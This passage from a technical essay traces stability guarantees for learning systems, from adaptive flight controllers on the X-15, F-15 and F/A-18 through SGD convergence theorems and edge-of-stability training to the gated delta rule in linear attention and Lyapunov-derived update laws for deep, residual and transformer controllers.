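Some designs avoid relying on the starting point. Sanner and Slotine gave their controller a second, non-learning part that takes over when the state leaves the region and drives the state back. Other designers use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the state approaches the edge of the region, so the state cannot reach the edge while V is bounded.

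Sun and Zou instead feed the network the desired state x_d, not the actual one. They split the unknown function into two parts:

F(x) = F(x_d) + [F(x) − F(x_d)]

The network learns only F(x_d). The designer chooses x_d and so knows its range in advance. Extra feedback counteracts the difference between F(x) and F(x_d), and the theorem then covers every bounded starting state, but the designer must know a limit on how much F can differ between any two states. For the cubic plant at x = 3 with a target of zero, the feedback would have to overcome a force of 27. The guarantee therefore relies on assumptions about the plant and the strength of the actuators instead of an assumption about the region.

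### The X-15 and the limits of high gain

The dependence on high gain matters for aircraft because their control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. The X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, had shown the consequences before any of these proofs existed. One of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller with no neural network and no stability proof. It compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a simple model and multiplied the difference by a large gain. The controller raised this gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly and lowered it when the oscillation passed a set size.

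NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) records that the system worked well for most of its 65 flights. It damped oscillations earlier during re-entry than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s, and engineers could design it without accurate aerodynamic data. But on two flights the aeroplane briefly became uncontrollable in roll after rapid commands from the pilot. The commands saturated the electronics, which hid the small oscillation that the gain adjustment depended on, so the gain rose above its critical value. The tail surfaces then reached their maximum speed. Since the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, the demand in pitch left them no speed to respond to roll commands.

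The same problem occurred on 15 November 1967, in an accident that killed the pilot, Michael Adams. After an electrical disturbance, the X-15 drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin, but the controller then went into a sustained oscillation, and the aeroplane broke apart at about 65,000 feet. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

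How much the update law contributed to the crash is open to argument. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a reconstructed MH-96, assuming that the electrical disturbance had made one tail surface 80 per cent less effective. The simulated aeroplane drifted, spun and crashed. They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on Lyapunov theory, which recovered from the same failure. This controller accounts for the limits of the control surfaces by calculating how much of the tracking error comes from saturation and learning only from the rest.

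They conclude that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe. The simulation supports a weaker conclusion, because the 80 per cent loss is an assumption and the simulated aeroplane never recovered from its spin, although the real one did. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) attributes the loss of the aircraft to failures of the electrical power, the controller and the instruments, which also affected the pilot's decisions. According to NASA (2015), engineers had considered the controller's oscillation harmless when they looked at it in isolation. A better update law could have removed one cause of the accident, but it would not have repaired the instruments.

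Kim notes that limits on actuator position and speed can destabilize an adaptive system, especially one meant to respond quickly, and extends a remedy called pseudo-control hedging. The neural-network controller estimates how much of its command the actuator did not deliver and holds the reference model back by that amount, so that the network doesn't learn from an error that no change in its weights could remove.

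### Neural networks on the X-36 and the F-15

The usual design for aircraft combined a network with feedback linearization. The controller inverted an approximate model of the aircraft to find the control-surface movements that should produce the desired motion. The network learned the error in this inversion and corrected for it. After damage or a failure, the error grew and the network had to make a larger correction.

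The X-36, a tailless research aircraft, flew twice with such a network in December 1998. The aircraft was piloted remotely, so the flights put no pilot at risk. The network was meant to compensate for failed control surfaces, which the engineers simulated in software.

NASA then tested a network on a piloted aeroplane, a heavily modified F-15. The network, whose update law included e-modification, used measurements of the aeroplane's response to change the control gains in flight, as Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe. In 2006 pilots flew the aeroplane with a simulated failure that froze one of the horizontal tail surfaces. The network generally improved the response in pitch, but the pilots found a tendency to oscillate in roll. They could return at any time to the aeroplane's conventional controller, which did not depend on the network.

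The mixed result is compatible with the theory, since a loop with bounded errors can still oscillate. The theorem also treats the command as independent of the aeroplane's response, whereas a pilot reacts to what the aeroplane has just done. When the controller is also changing its gains, the pilot and the controller can correct each other's corrections.

### The F/A-18 tests

In 2009 NASA asked specialists in adaptive control what it should test next. One recommendation was to study simpler algorithms, because engineers could verify them more easily. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues report in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers* that NASA chose a modified F/A-18 fighter and a controller with essentially one adaptive parameter each for pitch and roll.

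They compared three update laws. If p is the roll rate, pₘ the reference model's roll rate and θ the adaptive parameter, the simplest law for roll is, apart from constant factors,

dθ/dt = Γ(pₘ − p)p

This is the standard Lyapunov-derived law. It worked very well in the simulator when θ could represent the simulated damage. When it could not, or when the pilot gave rapid commands, some tracking error always remained and θ kept growing. The control surfaces then reached their maximum speed and the loop became unstable. This was another case of parameter drift, which researchers had first identified thirty years earlier.

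The second law has a damping term and a divisor:

dθ/dt = Γ[(pₘ − p)p − νp²θ]/(1 + Np²)

The damping pulls θ toward zero with a strength proportional to p². Unlike e-modification, it does not fade as the tracking error shrinks, so it leaves a steady error while the aeroplane is rolling. Learning and damping balance when pₘ − p = νθp. With ν = 0.02 and θ = 2, the model's roll rate is 4 per cent higher than the aeroplane's.

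The divisor in the second law slows learning during violent manoeuvres. For the same tracking error, the simplest law learns ten times as fast at 100 degrees per second as at 10, while the second law, with N = 0.01, learns about a fifth as fast. This addresses the sensitivity to large commands that had been a problem with the MIT rule. The third law adds a parameter in each axis to estimate disturbances directly.

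Two pilots flew the three versions and the non-adaptive controller, both with the aeroplane undamaged and with simulated damage that removed much of its damping in pitch or roll. In ten flights in 2011, the adaptive controllers compensated for the simulated damage and improved the handling about as much as the F-15's network had, though their design was far simpler. For failures of this kind, the network's ability to represent almost any function had brought little extra benefit. The flights also revealed several harmful interactions between pilot and controller, which the engineers found ways to fix.

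The flight tests did not rely on the proof for safety. The damage was simulated in software, and the pilot switched on the adaptive part as an addition to a fixed controller that could fly the aeroplane alone. The tests took place at 240 knots and 25,000 feet, where no unexpected combination of control surface movements could overload the structure and there was enough height to recover from a loss of control.

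### What certification requires beyond a proof

Hanson and colleagues wrote that adaptive controllers were still hard to verify with the usual methods for flight controls, because their behaviour is nonlinear and changes with time. For a conventional controller, engineers can fix the gains and calculate how much extra gain or delay the loop can tolerate at each flight condition. Military specifications have traditionally required a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels, which means the loop must remain stable if its gain doubles.

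A proof of boundedness doesn't provide such margins. For example, the controller for the drifting plant with two actuator lags has a gain of θ + 1, and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 32.4. When θ is 5, the gain can rise by a factor of 5.4 before reaching that limit. Under a constant disturbance of 1, the original update law raises θ to 15.2 in about 16 minutes. By then the tracking error has shrunk, but the margin has also fallen to a factor of 2.

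Engineers also have to check what the differential equations in a proof leave out. Hanson and colleagues list the noise, delay and sampling rate of each input, the actuator behind each output, and the effects of any of them failing. Every integrator needs a starting value and limits, and every division needs protection against a zero divisor. Each additional learning rate or filter setting can interact with the others. Civil authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration require further evidence that the software meets its specification. This work grows with the number of parameters and signals, which is a strong reason to prefer a single adaptive gain to a network.

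NASA followed this reasoning in the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System, a large rocket, and later tested it on the same F/A-18. The controller adjusts only the total gain of a conventional controller that engineers have already tuned. The gain rises when the vehicle follows its reference model poorly and falls when a filter detects unwanted oscillation, much as in the X-15. A leakage term returns the gain to 1 when no adaptation is needed. In flight, the researchers deliberately amplified a vibration of the F/A-18's structure until the loop became unstable, and the adaptive controller suppressed the vibration.

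## Gradient descent at scale, 1951 to 2026

NASA's rocket controller adapts a single gain, whereas developers of language models adjust billions of parameters with variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Convergence theorems for SGD have existed since 1951, but they concern the training loss, not the trained model's behavior. Since 2021, experiments have shown that ordinary training often violates the main condition of these theorems.

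### What the theorems establish

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level at which a noisy experiment gives a chosen average response. One example is the dose to which half of all subjects respond, when each test shows only whether one subject responded. Let xₙ be the dose in test n, and let yₙ be 1 if the subject responds and 0 if not. The experimenter sets the next dose by

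xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + γₙ(½ − yₙ)

The dose goes down after each response and up after each failure to respond. In modern form, the step sizes must satisfy

Σγₙ = ∞ and Σγₙ² < ∞

The first condition lets the steps cover any distance, and the second limits the total effect of the noise. Steps of 1/n satisfy both. Steps of 1/n² add up to only 1.64, so the dose could never move more than 0.82 from its starting value. Constant steps violate the second condition, and the dose never stops reacting to chance results.

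The proof follows the expected squared distance between xₙ and the right dose. Each test changes it by

γₙ² · (spread of the responses) − 2γₙ · (average pull towards the right dose)

The first terms have a finite sum, and the squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the second terms must have a finite sum too. Since the γₙ add up to infinity, the pull must come arbitrarily close to zero, which happens only near the right dose. The argument resembles a Lyapunov proof with the squared parameter error as V, except that V needs to fall only on average and in the long run.

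In SGD, the response is the slope of the loss, and the target is zero. Robbins and Monro assumed that the average response lies below the target on one side of the answer and above it on the other. This assumption means that the loss has a single valley, which isn't true of a neural network's loss.

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, removed this restriction. They assume that the loss f has a lower limit and is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Without noise, a step of size γ then gives

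f(θₖ₊₁) ≤ f(θₖ) − γ(1 − Lγ/2)‖∇f(θₖ)‖²

This inequality is the descent lemma. If γ is below 2/L, the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero, so the loss serves as V.

With noise, they assume that the gradient estimates are correct on average and have a variance of at most σ². If Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one, N steps of constant size γ give an average squared gradient of at most

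(2Δ + Lσ²Nγ²) / (N(2γ − Lγ²))

For L = σ = Δ = 1, taking 10,000 steps of size 0.014 gives a limit of about 0.014, which corresponds to a gradient of size 0.12. Taking a hundred times as many steps, each a tenth as large, reduces that size only to about 0.038. The theorem applies to a randomly chosen step of the run because one cannot tell from noisy measurements which step had the smallest gradient.

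A small gradient can occur at a good minimum, a poor one, or a flat stretch on the way down. The theorem also doesn't describe how the trained model behaves. If every training label were wrong, the theorem would still hold, and the model would learn the wrong answers.

### The step limit on a computer

L is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss, and curvature limits how large a step can safely be. Along a direction of curvature λ, the loss is λx²/2, where x is the displacement from the minimum, and each step of size γ multiplies x by 1 − γλ. The distance to the minimum therefore shrinks only if γ is below 2/λ. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a loss whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other, so γ must be below 0.1. With a step size of 0.09, the multipliers are −0.8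 and 0.91, and both distances shrink. With 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89, and after 20 steps the distance in the steeper direction has grown 38-fold.

In continuous time there is no such limit, because the law dθ/dt = −γ∇f lowers the loss at the rate γ‖∇f‖² however large γ is. The proofs for most of the adaptive laws in the earlier sections also assume continuous time, but a digital controller acts in discrete steps.

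The difference is easy to calculate when the error depends on the parameters without a lag, as e = θ̃ᵀφ. If V is the squared length of θ̃, one step of the gradient law changes it by

−γe²(2 − γ‖φ‖²)

V therefore falls only if γ‖φ‖² is below 2. This is the same limit as before, since ‖φ‖² is the curvature of e²/2 along φ.

The Lyapunov redesign of the MIT rule, dk/dt = −g·e·r, is stable on a plant with a first-order lag for every g and every bounded command when k is adjusted continuously. If a computer instead updates k every h seconds, the plant and model gains are 1, and the pilot holds the command at R, the loop is stable only if h is below 1/(gR²). Stability then depends on the size of the command, a dependence the redesign had removed. With g = 1, one update per second is just at the limit for a command of 1, but a command of 100 requires more than 10,000 updates per second.

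The smooth projection operator has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, the parameters were at (4.5, 0), the outer limit on their length was 5, and the operator reduced an update rate of (1, 1) to (0.53, 1). If a computer applies that reduced rate for one second, the parameters land at (5.03, 1), outside the set they were proven to stay in.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, measured where continuous gradient descent stops describing training accurately. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, with ten optimizers and step sizes from one ten-millionth to about 1. After they corrected for each optimizer's overall gain, the runs with small steps followed almost the same path as continuous gradient descent. The paths separated as the step size approached each optimizer's stability limit.

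### Training at the edge of stability

The descent lemma requires the largest curvature to stay below 2/γ, but Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that training can work when it does not. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step and so has no sampling noise. The largest curvature rose to 2/γ and then stayed there or just above. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability and observed it in many networks, including a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

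Keeping the step size small enough for the lemma to apply would have made training very slow. Along the continuous path for one image classifier, the largest curvature rose from about 6 to 2,228. A step size below 2/2,228 would have required at least 16,622 steps, but the network trained in 329 steps with a step size of 0.16. At that step size, the lemma covers curvatures only up to 12.5.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the weights do not diverge. The lemma's quadratic model has fixed curvature, but oscillation in a steep direction pushes the weights towards flatter regions. For example, in the loss yx²/2, the weight y is also the curvature in the x direction. The gradient with respect to y is x²/2, which is positive whenever x is nonzero, so gradient descent lowers y as x oscillates.

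With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. If gradient descent starts at x = 1 and y = 21, x at first changes sign at each step and grows, and the loss rises from 10.5 to about 33. After ten steps y is below 20 and the oscillation begins to shrink. It dies out with y at about 18.6. In a network, the curvature then tends to rise again and the cycle repeats. As of 2024, this rise in curvature was still unexplained.

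Cohen, Damian and colleagues also derived an equation for the smoothed path of the weights. The loss along this path falls steadily, somewhat like a Lyapunov function, even though the actual loss keeps jumping. The derivation is informal, and the evidence for the equation is that it accurately predicts full-batch training. *Edge Flow* (2026) offers another continuous model, which also reproduces the jumps in the loss.

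According to *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), sampling noise can make SGD unstable even when the largest curvature of the full loss is below 2/γ, the stability limit for full-batch descent with step size γ. Suppose half of all batches have a curvature of 30 and the other half have none, so the average is 15. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20, and full-batch descent is stable because it multiplies x by −0.5 at each step. SGD multiplies x by either −2 or 1, so x² grows by a factor of 2.5 per step on average.

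Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, also shifts the limit. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) measured curvature along the gradients of individual batches. With momentum m, this curvature settled at 2(1 − m)/γ for small batches and 2(1 + m)/γ for large ones. For the common value m = 0.9, these levels differ by a factor of 19.

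Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. From each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), they continued training on a quadratic approximation of the loss. They first cancelled a small negative curvature that would have made this training diverge at any step size.

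At many of the more than 3,000 checkpoints, the approximation stayed bounded at step sizes up to about the one used in training and diverged just above it. This edge disappeared with small batches and after large enough cuts in the step size, such as engineers usually make towards the end of a run. Training itself also had an upper limit on step size. With a peak step size of 0.04, the estimated critical step was only a tenth as large as the one used, and the final loss was worse than with smaller steps.

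*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that curvature also rises as a model with 7 billion parameters trains. Engineers increasingly train language models with Muon, an optimizer that makes the update to each weight matrix about equally strong in every direction the gradient contains. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version without momentum in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Curvature, suitably redefined, again settled near 2/γ, but it no longer determined whether the next step would raise the loss.

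### Why a training run can afford instability

If the loss rises during a training run and does not recover, engineers can return to a checkpoint and try a smaller step size. Chen and colleagues tested changing the step size at checkpoints in models with 22 million and 130 million parameters. Raising it could increase the loss at first and still give a lower loss on held-out data at the end of the run.

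In the example above, the network recovers because oscillation reduces the curvature that caused it. An autopilot may lack such a mechanism, and an aeroplane cannot return to a checkpoint. In the MIT rule's loop with a second-order lag, stability depends on gR², where the designer sets g and the pilot sets R. Oscillation changes neither, so it grows until the control surfaces reach their limits.

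The theorems for SGD also assume conditions that a control loop may not meet. Ghadimi and Lan allow the data distribution to depend on the parameters, as it does in a control loop, but they require unbiased gradient estimates, which an autopilot's designer cannot calculate without the plant's equations. They also assume a single bound on the noise variance for all parameter values, whereas gradient errors in a control loop can grow with the signals.

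### The repairs in machine learning

Gaudio and colleagues match the repairs used in control with those used in machine learning, and the correspondence also extends to normalized steps. The formulas are similar, but the methods correspond less closely in practice.

| Adaptive control | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Sigma-modification: dθ/dt = −γ(φe + σθ) | Weight decay: θ ← θ − γ∇f − γσθ |
| Dead zone: no update while the error is below a set size | Early stopping: training ends when the error on validation data starts to rise |
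| Projection operator: removes the outward part of an update near the boundary | Projected descent: takes the full step, then moves to the nearest allowed point |
| Normalized law: divides the update by 1 + μ‖φ‖² | Adam: divides by the root of the average recent squared gradient |

Weight decay and sigma-modification are identical only for plain gradient descent. If a matrix Γ sets a different learning speed for each parameter, sigma-modification in Patil's form adds −σΓθ to the update, so a parameter that learns a hundred times as fast also shrinks a hundred times as fast. AdamW scales the gradient for each weight separately but shrinks all weights by the same fraction. With a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 6,900 steps.

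Early stopping uses separate data instead of the current error and, unlike a dead zone, does not need a known limit on the disturbance. The hinge loss, a common loss for classifiers, is arguably more similar to a dead zone. It is zero for any example that the model classifies correctly by a sufficient margin, so that example causes no update until its margin becomes too small.

Projected descent corrects the parameters after the step, so it avoids the overshoot of the sampled projection operator. But Gaudio and colleagues note that without physical limits to go by, the designer often has to invent the set of allowed values.

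The normalized laws differ most in what happens as the error shrinks. With one parameter, φ = 10 and μ = 1, the control law's update is about 0.1 for an error of 1 and 0.001 for an error of 0.01. Dividing the gradient φe by its own size, as Adam roughly does when gradients are steady, gives an update of 1 in both cases. Adam's steps therefore need not shrink as the fit improves, and engineers reduce the step size by a schedule instead. (A related device, clipping, caps the length of a gradient, and differentially private SGD uses it to guarantee privacy.)

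Normalized steps and weight decay together do give a simple guarantee. If no update is larger than 1 before scaling by γ, and γσ is below 1, then

‖θₖ₊₁‖ ≤ (1 − γσ)‖θₖ‖ + γ

With weight decay σ and updates of norm at most 1, ‖θ‖ shrinks towards 1/σ from any larger value and stays at or below 1/σ once it is there. With a decay of 0.1, the limit is 10. Exact Muon updates satisfy this condition if one measures a matrix by how much it can stretch a vector, and Chen and colleagues cite theory that connects Muon with weight decay to limits of this kind. The bound holds for any loss and any data, but like sigma-modification, it limits the size of the weights without ensuring that they are correct.

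Control theorists have also modified Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which uses momentum to converge faster than gradient descent on a fixed convex loss. According to Gaudio and colleagues, many such methods become inadequate when the inputs change with time. They describe a version that passes the gradient law through a second filter, which speeds up or slows down with the size of the regressor. This version has a stability proof that covers changing regressors, including in adaptive control loops.

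### Regret with and without noise

For linear regression, Gaudio and colleagues replace the √T bound on regret with a constant, which follows from the step calculation above. If φ always has length 1 and γ = 1, each step lowers V by exactly e², so the squared errors can never add up to more than the initial V. For example, if the initial parameter error has length 3, their sum is at most 9, however many steps the rule runs. The best fixed parameters make no errors in this setting, so this sum is also the regret. Another rule could therefore improve on the bound by at most a constant.

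This calculation assumes that the error comes entirely from wrong parameters. Suppose instead that φ is always 1, the true parameter is zero, and each measurement contains independent noise of variance 1. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate fluctuates around zero with a variance of 0.053. Over 10,000 steps, its total squared error exceeds that of the best fixed parameter by about 530, and the excess grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the rule starts from the correct value, a step size of 1/√k at step k reduces the excess to a little over 100, and a step size of 1/k reduces it to about 11.

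Shrinking steps work well here because the true parameter never changes. If it jumped after 10,000 steps, the rule with steps of 1/k would need another 10,000 steps to make up half the difference, while the rule with a constant step size would need seven. For this reason, controllers for plants that may change usually keep learning at a constant speed and accept the effect of the noise.

### A learning rule inside a language model

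A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but some recent models contain a memory that keeps learning as the model processes text. Standard attention, which a model uses to look up earlier text, stores an entry for every token (a word or piece of a word), so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention instead uses a matrix S of fixed size. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, then updates S so that Sk will later be close to v.

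*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced the gated delta rule for this memory. *ATMA* (2026), a design for long texts, has it in the form

S ← αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

With α = 1, the update becomes S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ, which is gradient descent on the squared retrieval error ‖v − Sk‖²/2. The key k is the regressor and β is the step size. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) compares this correction to the Widrow-Hoff rule, a classic method for adjusting linear predictors. The forget gate α shrinks the old contents of S at each token, which acts as leakage.

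The proof that S stays bounded is short. Let k have length 1, let β lie between 0 and 2, and let |v| be the largest length of any value. The matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies the direction of k by 1 − β, which lies between −1 and 1, and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. It therefore cannot enlarge S. The new entry βvkᵀ has size at most β|v|, so

‖S_new‖ ≤ α‖S_old‖ + β|v|

If α is below 1 and the memory starts empty, its size can never exceed

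β|v| / (1 − α)

because a memory exactly that large could not grow at the next step. If α and β vary from token to token, the largest value of each gives a valid bound.

With α = 0.99, β = 0.5 and |v| = 1, the bound is 50. It is exact only at β = 2, where repeating one key with values of alternating sign brings the memory arbitrarily close to the bound. For smaller β, the correction along k also removes part of what the memory already holds. Taking this into account gives a second bound,

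|v| · √(β / ((2 − β)(1 − α²)))

which is about 4.1 for the same numbers. Longer memory weakens both bounds. With α = 0.99, an entry that nothing overwrites fades to half its size in 69 tokens. With α = 0.9999 it lasts about 6,900 tokens, but the first bound rises to 5,000 and the second to about 41.

Designers do not always enforce all the conditions. The curvature, ‖k‖², again limits β. *ATMA* reports that the memory diverged in tests with keys whose squared length equalled their number of entries. With 128 entries, a typical number, β would have to stay below 2/128, or about 0.016. Most designs therefore scale keys to length 1. According to *STEPQuant* (2026), β stays between 0 and 1 in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, a variant with a separate forget gate for each entry of the key.

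The other two conditions are less certain to hold. *Muir* (2026) describes a design that scales queries and keys to length 1 but leaves the values unscaled, so the rule itself sets no limit on |v|. *KDA+* (2026) allows the forget gate α to equal 1, which makes the denominator 1 − α zero and removes the bound. *ATMA*'s proof requires the gate to stay below a fixed value less than 1. The paper claims only that the memory remained stable at the text lengths tested, and does not claim to prove that the whole network is stable.

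Without a forget gate, varied keys can still limit the size of S. For random keys and a suitable step size, *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) shows that, in the long run, the average squared size of S is at most twice the average squared length of the values, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the average of kkᵀ. That eigenvalue measures how often the keys point in their rarest direction, much as persistent excitation does for a regressor. For keys with 128 entries spread evenly over all directions, it is 1/128, so the typical size of S is at most 16 times that of the values. If the text rarely produces keys in some direction, the eigenvalue approaches zero and the limit grows without bound.

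## Lyapunov-derived laws for deep networks, 2021 to 2026

The boundedness proof for the gated delta rule is short because the memory's output, Sk, is linear in S, the matrix that the rule adjusts. The output of a deep network is not linear in its weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. For this reason, Lyapunov-derived laws long covered only networks with one hidden layer. Some later designs used deeper networks but adapted only the last layer during operation and retrained the others offline. Omkar Sudhir Patil, Duc Le, Max Greene and Warren Dixon then derived a law for every layer of a deep network, published online in 2021 and in print in 2022.

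### Why depth was an obstacle

One of the simplest deep networks is a chain of ten layers with one linear unit each. For an input of 1, its output is the product w₁w₂…w₁₀. If each ideal weight is wᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the weight error, the ideal output is the product of these ten sums, which expands into 1,024 terms. One is the current output, ten contain a single weight error, and the other 1,013 contain products of two or more errors. The two-layer controller of Lewis and colleagues had one such product, and its update law needed an extra term to handle it, but adding a separate correction for each of 1,013 products would be impractical.

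Patil, Le, Greene and Dixon used a first-order expansion in the weights. Let Φ(x, θ) be the network's output, θ the current weights, θ* the ideal ones and θ̃ = θ* − θ. Then

Φ(x, θ*) − Φ(x, θ) = Φ′θ̃ + R

where Φ′ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and the remainder R collects all the products of errors. Φ′ now takes the place of the regressor, and backpropagation can compute it.

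Patil, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control*, give a controller of this type for the plant dx/dt = f(x) + u, where f is unknown. With e = x − x_d, the difference between the actual and desired states, it is

u = dx_d/dt − Φ(x, θ) − ke − s·sgn(e)

dθ/dt = ΓΦ′ᵀe

Here sgn(e) is the sign of each component of e, k and s are feedback gains, and Γ sets the learning speeds. The update law is plain backpropagation with the tracking error in place of the output error. With V = ‖e‖²/2 + θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃/2, the terms in Φ′θ̃ cancel as they would for a linear model, which leaves

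dV/dt = −k‖e‖² + eᵀ(R + ε) − s‖e‖₁

where ε is the network's fitting error and ‖e‖₁ adds up the sizes of the components of e. If s is larger than the greatest possible ε and R together, V falls whenever e is not zero, and the tracking error converges to zero.

The expansion simplifies the update law but requires stronger feedback, because the sign feedback has to be stronger than R. In the ten-layer chain with all current weights at 1, R is about 0.005 if the ideal weights are 1.01, about 0.6 if they are 1.1, and 1,013 if they are 2. The proof therefore needs either small weight errors or very strong feedback. This is why the theorem requires the tracking and weight errors to start within a set distance of zero, where a known bound on R holds. Since V cannot rise, errors that start there stay small enough for the bound to keep holding and for x to remain where the network can approximate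 f.

Patil and colleagues note that a designer can drop the sign feedback and add sigma-modification or e-modification. The controller then no longer needs the bounds on ε and R, but the guarantee is only that the error is ultimately bounded.

### Residual and recurrent networks

Depth can also slow learning in the early layers. If every weight in the ten-layer chain is 0.05, the derivative of the output with respect to the first weight is 0.05⁹, or about two trillionths, so the first layer hardly learns. The stability proof does not rule this out, because V also does not rise when the network learns nothing.

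A residual network adds a shortcut around each block of layers, so the block's output is its input plus a correction. With these shortcuts, each layer in the chain multiplies its input by 1 + w instead of w, and the same derivative becomes 1.05⁹, or about 1.55. The 2024 paper derives an update law for networks with any number of shortcuts. In simulation, the researchers controlled a plant with ten states, using a network with 20 hidden layers of ten units each, about 2,000 weights in all. They ran each deep network from 10,000 random sets of initial weights and compared the best runs.

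| Network | Tracking error | Error in fitting f |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, 20 hidden layers | 0.329 | 3.395 |
| Same layers without shortcuts | 0.912 | 9.636 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 0.727 | 6.187 |
| One hidden layer, 100 units | 0.560 | 4.979 |

The paper's headline result is that the residual network improved on the deep network without shortcuts by about 64 per cent, but the latter barely learned. Its initial weights lay between −0.05 and 0.05. A random layer with such weights shrinks a signal about elevenfold, so almost no signal is left after 20 layers. The deep network without shortcuts did worse than a network with a single hidden layer of ten units. The network with a single hidden layer of 100 units has as many weights as the residual network and is a better baseline. Compared with that baseline, the residual network reduced the tracking error by 41 per cent and the fitting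 error by 32 per cent.

All the controllers had the same feedback gains, and neither one-layer network brought the error to zero, so the sign feedback, with s = 2, was too weak to do so without a good network. With e-modification in place of the sign feedback and k raised from 2 to 20, the residual network kept the tracking error within about 0.15.

The same research group extended the method to networks with memory, which can use past signals as well as the present state. A recurrent network feeds its own hidden signals back as inputs at the next step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates that control what it keeps and forgets, but it still compresses the whole past into a state of fixed size. Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025) cite this compression as a reason to try a transformer, which can directly access every step in a window of recent data (*Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer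 (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*).

### A transformer that learns in flight

The transformer controller is for a plant with random disturbances:

dx = (f(x) + g₁(x)u)dt + g₂(x)Σdω

Here ω is a Wiener process, the standard model of continuous random noise, and Σ scales it. The designer knows g₁, which describes how the controls act, but not f or g₂. The controller applies

u = g₁⁺(dx_d/dt − k_e·e − Φ)

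where g₁⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of g₁ and converts a desired motion into control inputs. The network output Φ has to match f plus a correction for the way the noise changes with the state.

The network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the last 20 values of the state, the desired state and the tracking error. The decoder takes the network's last 20 outputs and uses attention to find relevant patterns in the encoder's result. Because the inputs are already numbers, the network does not need the embedding layer that a language model uses to turn words into vectors.

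All the weights change during operation, without earlier training, according to

dθ/dt = proj(ΓΦ′ᵀe − Γσθ)

This law combines the gradient law with two repairs from the 1980s. The first is sigma-modification, which is the term −Γσθ. The second is the projection operator, which keeps the length of θ within a chosen radius θ̄. The Lyapunov function is again V = ‖e‖²/2 + θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃/2.

The researchers tested the controller on a four-rotor drone, the Freefly Astro, which weighs up to 8.7 kilograms. The drone flew a horizontal figure of eight, 15 metres long and 6 metres wide, at a height of 2.5 metres. For n states, N layers in each part, a window of τ steps and d_f hidden units in each feedforward block, the number of weights is

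p = 48Nn²τ + 8Nnτd_f + n²τ

The flight used n = 6, N = 1, τ = 20 and d_f = 5, which gave the network 40,080 weights, about 20 times as many as the residual network. Of these, 34,560 were in the attention blocks, 4,800 in the feedforward blocks and 720 in the output layer. The loop was designed to run 50 times a second, but the computation was so slow that commands reached the drone's autopilot only about 20 times a second.

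The drone started from rest while the target was already moving at 1.4 metres per second, and the tracking error peaked at about 1.5 metres. After ten seconds the error had settled to between 0.1 and 0.3 metres. Over the 240 seconds, the root-mean-square error was 0.2175 metres.

### How large the guaranteed bound is

With random noise, V can rise at any moment, so the proof deals with its expected rate of change. Let z combine the tracking error e and the weight error θ̃. Akbari and colleagues show that the expected rate is at most

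−(b₀ − ρ)‖z‖² + b₁

with

b₀ = min(k_e/2, σ/2)

b₁ = ε̄²/(2k_e) + σθ̄²/2 + a term for the noise

Here ε̄ is the largest fitting error, and ρ, which grows with ‖z‖, bounds the effect of the remainder R. The designer chooses a positive rate b₂, and the gain condition requires b₀ to exceed ρ by at least b₂ throughout a region of radius r. This region must be large enough to contain the starting errors and the final bound. Inside it, V falls on average whenever ‖z‖² exceeds b₁/b₂.

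The theorem concludes that ‖z‖ eventually stays below a limit B with probability at least 1 − ϑ. Long after the start,

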